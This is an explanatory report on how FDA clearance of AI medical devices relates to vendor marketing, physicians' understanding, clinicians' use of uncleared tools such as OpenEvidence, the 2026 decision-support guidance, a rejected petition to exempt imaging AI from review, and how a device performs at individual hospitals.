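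Clinicians may also assume that clearance covers functions the FDA never reviewed. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared manufacturers' marketing with the 510(k) summaries of 119 devices cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *12% of AI-enabled medical devices had marketing discrepancies* (2023), the marketing was consistent with the summary for 80.67% of devices, debatable for 6.72% and inconsistent for 12.61% (15 devices).

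Radiology Business reported that some vendors advertised AI functions that the clearance did not include. OR Manager (2023) reported that ten of the 75 radiology devices had inconsistent marketing, and quoted the researchers as saying that they did not mean to suggest the products were unsafe. Aphinyanaphongs said more bluntly in AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech* (2023) that "some AI companies exaggerate what is approved".

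A sales representative can truthfully call such a product FDA cleared. A doctor would have to find the clearance summary and compare it with the brochure to discover that the clearance does not cover the advertised AI function. The study covers only five months of clearances, and most of today's devices were cleared later. Nobody appears to have checked whether clinicians believed the inaccurate claims.

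### What physicians know about FDA standards

Most physicians say they know little about how the FDA authorises devices. Sanket Dhruva and colleagues surveyed 509 American internists, cardiologists and oncologists for a study published in January 2024. UCSF Health's *Physician Survey Shows Lack of Understanding of the FDA's Approval Process* (2024) reports that 17% claimed at least a moderate understanding of device approval, compared with 41% for drugs.

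The physicians trusted the agency despite their lack of knowledge. Two-thirds (66%) thought its standard for approving new devices was about right, although more than a quarter thought it was too flexible about evidence. Yet 60% said the FDA should require two or more randomised trials for most new devices. If everyone answered both questions, at least 26% of the physicians (66 + 60 − 100) must have both supported the current standard and wanted these trials. Some of them probably supported the standard because they thought it already required such trials.

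Few AI devices would meet that standard, since only one in forty had even one registered prospective trial, and those trials were not necessarily randomised. The comparison is inexact because the survey asked mainly about high-risk devices, while most AI devices are moderate-risk. The survey also included no radiologists, who use most of the AI devices on the market and might know more about clearance. FDAnews' *Survey Says Physicians Have Limited Understanding of FDA Drug, Device Approvals* (2024) reports that 39% of those surveyed responded and that cardiologists were the most confident about devices.

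The survey measured how much physicians thought they knew, while an earlier one tested their knowledge, though only of FDA drug approval. In that earlier survey, described in Fierce Biotech's *U.S. docs know scarily little about the FDA process for new drugs* (2016), 73% wrongly believed that FDA approval meant a drug was about as effective as others already approved. Physicians could easily make the same mistake about devices, which would lead them to treat all cleared products as equally good.

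Medical training may be partly to blame. SADS Foundation's *How Much Do Physicians Really Know About FDA Drug and Device Regulation* (2024) says that medical education at every level rarely covers how the FDA approves products. Aaron Kesselheim, who worked on both surveys, said in KFF Health News' *Survey Suggests Disconnect Between What Physicians Expect When New Drugs Are Approved* (2016) that physicians rely on "their perception of what FDA approved actually means". In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the doctor overestimated how strict the review was and so drew far too strong a conclusion from clearance.

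### Wide use without clearance

Clinicians have also adopted AI that has no clearance. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes research on OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Anupam Jena and colleagues studied its use by 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners in the United States. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of their questions concerned clinical decisions, particularly about treatment.

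OpenEvidence uses a large language model. According to Mesko, the FDA had authorised no device of that kind by September 2026. The company's website described the product as an "experimental technology demonstrator" that does not provide medical advice, diagnosis or treatment (OpenEvidence, 2025).

LumineticsCore, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, had almost the opposite history, with FDA authorisation and broad support but little use. Typing a question takes seconds, while an eye test requires equipment, staff and a patient with diabetes. That difference in effort probably explains more of the gap in use than regulation does.

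OpenEvidence also bypassed hospital purchasing. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), it is free to anyone with the identification number the government issues to licensed providers, and drug and device companies pay for it through advertising. A doctor can therefore start using it without a committee, a contract or an IT department. The company licenses content from leading journals such as *JAMA*, whose names may reassure doctors much as clearance would, though the research did not test this.

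Doctors can sometimes check an answer against the sources it cites, which they cannot do with an alert from imaging software. But checking is harder outside their own specialty, and *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article about a study, reports that 35% to 88% of doctors' questions, depending on the specialty, were about another field. It adds that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the study did not measure whether the answers were correct. *Generalist Versus Specialist*, by Spichak, describes a general lack of independent evaluations of such tools.

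Clinicians' use of OpenEvidence shows that they will use AI that lacks FDA clearance for clinical decisions. But some may have assumed that the FDA had reviewed the product or that the law did not require a review, so this does not show that they would ignore a lack of clearance if they knew of it. Imaging software generally still needs clearance to be sold, and CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) reports that buyers increasingly require it too. The American College of Radiology (2026) noted that, where the law requires FDA clearance, a device must have it to meet the criteria for a permanent billing code, so a device without clearance may be harder to bill for.

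### The 2026 guidance on decision support

The law is unclear about whether OpenEvidence needs clearance. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, says that such products are hard to classify because users can ask them almost anything. A doctor might ask for a summary of a guideline, or might describe a patient and receive a single diagnosis. The second use could make the software a device.

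The FDA set out its current position in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which interprets the exclusion Congress created in 2016. Software meets the four criteria for this exclusion if it does not analyse medical images or certain signals, works with medical information, offers recommendations to support a health professional's decision, and lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations.

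The main change is to the third criterion. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options as a device. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains that the agency has removed that wording, although it still says that a "specific" output or directive fails the criterion. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against the software, a policy known as enforcement discretion.

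Suppose a program checks a patient's records and recommends a single antibiotic. If the patient's allergies rule out every alternative, the FDA will probably not require clearance. If a second drug would also be suitable, the program may still need it. But people may disagree about whether the second drug is suitable, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate".

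Commentators disagree about how much has changed. *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the agency made the update without public input and meant it to encourage the adoption of AI products. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, concluded that the FDA had softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. Imaging software gains little from the update because it still fails the first criterion (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026).

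The change makes a lack of clearance harder for clinicians to interpret. A decision support program without clearance may fall outside the legal definition of a device, may be a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate, or may be a device that its vendor is selling unlawfully. Clinicians cannot tell from the program itself which of these applies.

### Proposals to exempt imaging AI from review

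Imaging software would have gained much more from the exemption that Harrison.ai requested in October 2025. The outgoing US health secretary had already proposed permanently exempting several kinds of device, and the American College of Radiology, RSNA and a third society opposed that proposal in early 2021 (Diagnostic Imaging, *Radiology Groups Push HHS to Reject Proposal for Permanent De-Regulation*, 2021).

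Harrison.ai argued that the 510(k) process is burdensome and poorly suited to software that changes quickly. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the company's complaint that manufacturers often seek clearance for only a few narrow uses, so American customers get a more limited product than European ones. Under the proposed pathway, manufacturers would have had to monitor the device's performance after sale and supply it only to hospitals that trained their staff to use it.

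RSNA opposed the exemption outright. It argued that a company's success with mammography software is weak evidence of how well its lung nodule software works, because the images, patients and risks differ. It also objected that physicians would have to trust the developer instead of the evidence.

The American College of Radiology was more conciliatory and listed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition. It wanted each manufacturer to publish a summary of its device's performance and to take part in an independent national registry. It gave its own registry, Assess-AI, as one example, so it stood to benefit from that condition. But its concern about publication had a practical basis, since 510(k) summaries, despite their gaps, are the main public source of information about these devices, and exempt devices would not have had them.

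Members the college consulted also worried that responsibility for checking devices would move from the FDA to hospitals, which receive no separate payment for this work. Large institutions might manage, but most practices would have to rely on manufacturers' assurances. Some members also worried about how an exemption might affect their legal liability. This suggests radiologists value clearance partly as protection, as the doctor in Singapore valued a tool's wide use.

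Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition, according to Carey. The FDA refused it, noting that manufacturers would have decided for themselves how to control their devices' risks and that the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate their individual plans.

### Clearance and local performance

Clinicians have good reasons to rely on clearance. The FDA's reviewers can read confidential test results and withhold clearance until the manufacturer corrects a problem, whereas a radiologist usually sees only the summary and the brochure. The agency has put imaging software on hold over testing problems, and many of the manufacturers already had authorisation for a similar product, so experience had not prevented the problems. Without the review, hospitals might have bought these products unaware that the tests were inadequate. Clearance also commits the manufacturer to a stated use,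 which hospitals can check the marketing against.

A small practice could not reproduce this work. If it refused to trust the FDA, it would probably end up trusting the vendor.

FDA review cannot establish how a device will perform at a particular hospital, where scanners, patients and ways of working differ from those in the manufacturer's tests. RSNA defended clearance, but wrote in the same letter that many radiology practices find that AI models do not perform as expected on their own patients. Healthcare Brew (2025) cites a review which found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before authorisation often do worse in varied real-world settings.

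A device can also be much less useful at one hospital than at another even if it is equally accurate at both. Suppose a triage program flags 90% of scans that show appendicitis and 10% of scans that do not. At a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 scans show appendicitis, it flags 90 of them and 90 of the other 900, so half of its alerts are correct. At a hospital where only 10 of every 1,000 scans show appendicitis, it flags 9 of them and 99 of the other 990, so only one alert in twelve is correct, and radiologists there might soon stop opening the alerts.

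Both hospitals have the same cleared device. Each could do this calculation before buying if it knew how common appendicitis was among its patients, but it would still have to test whether the program flags 90% of cases on its own scanners.
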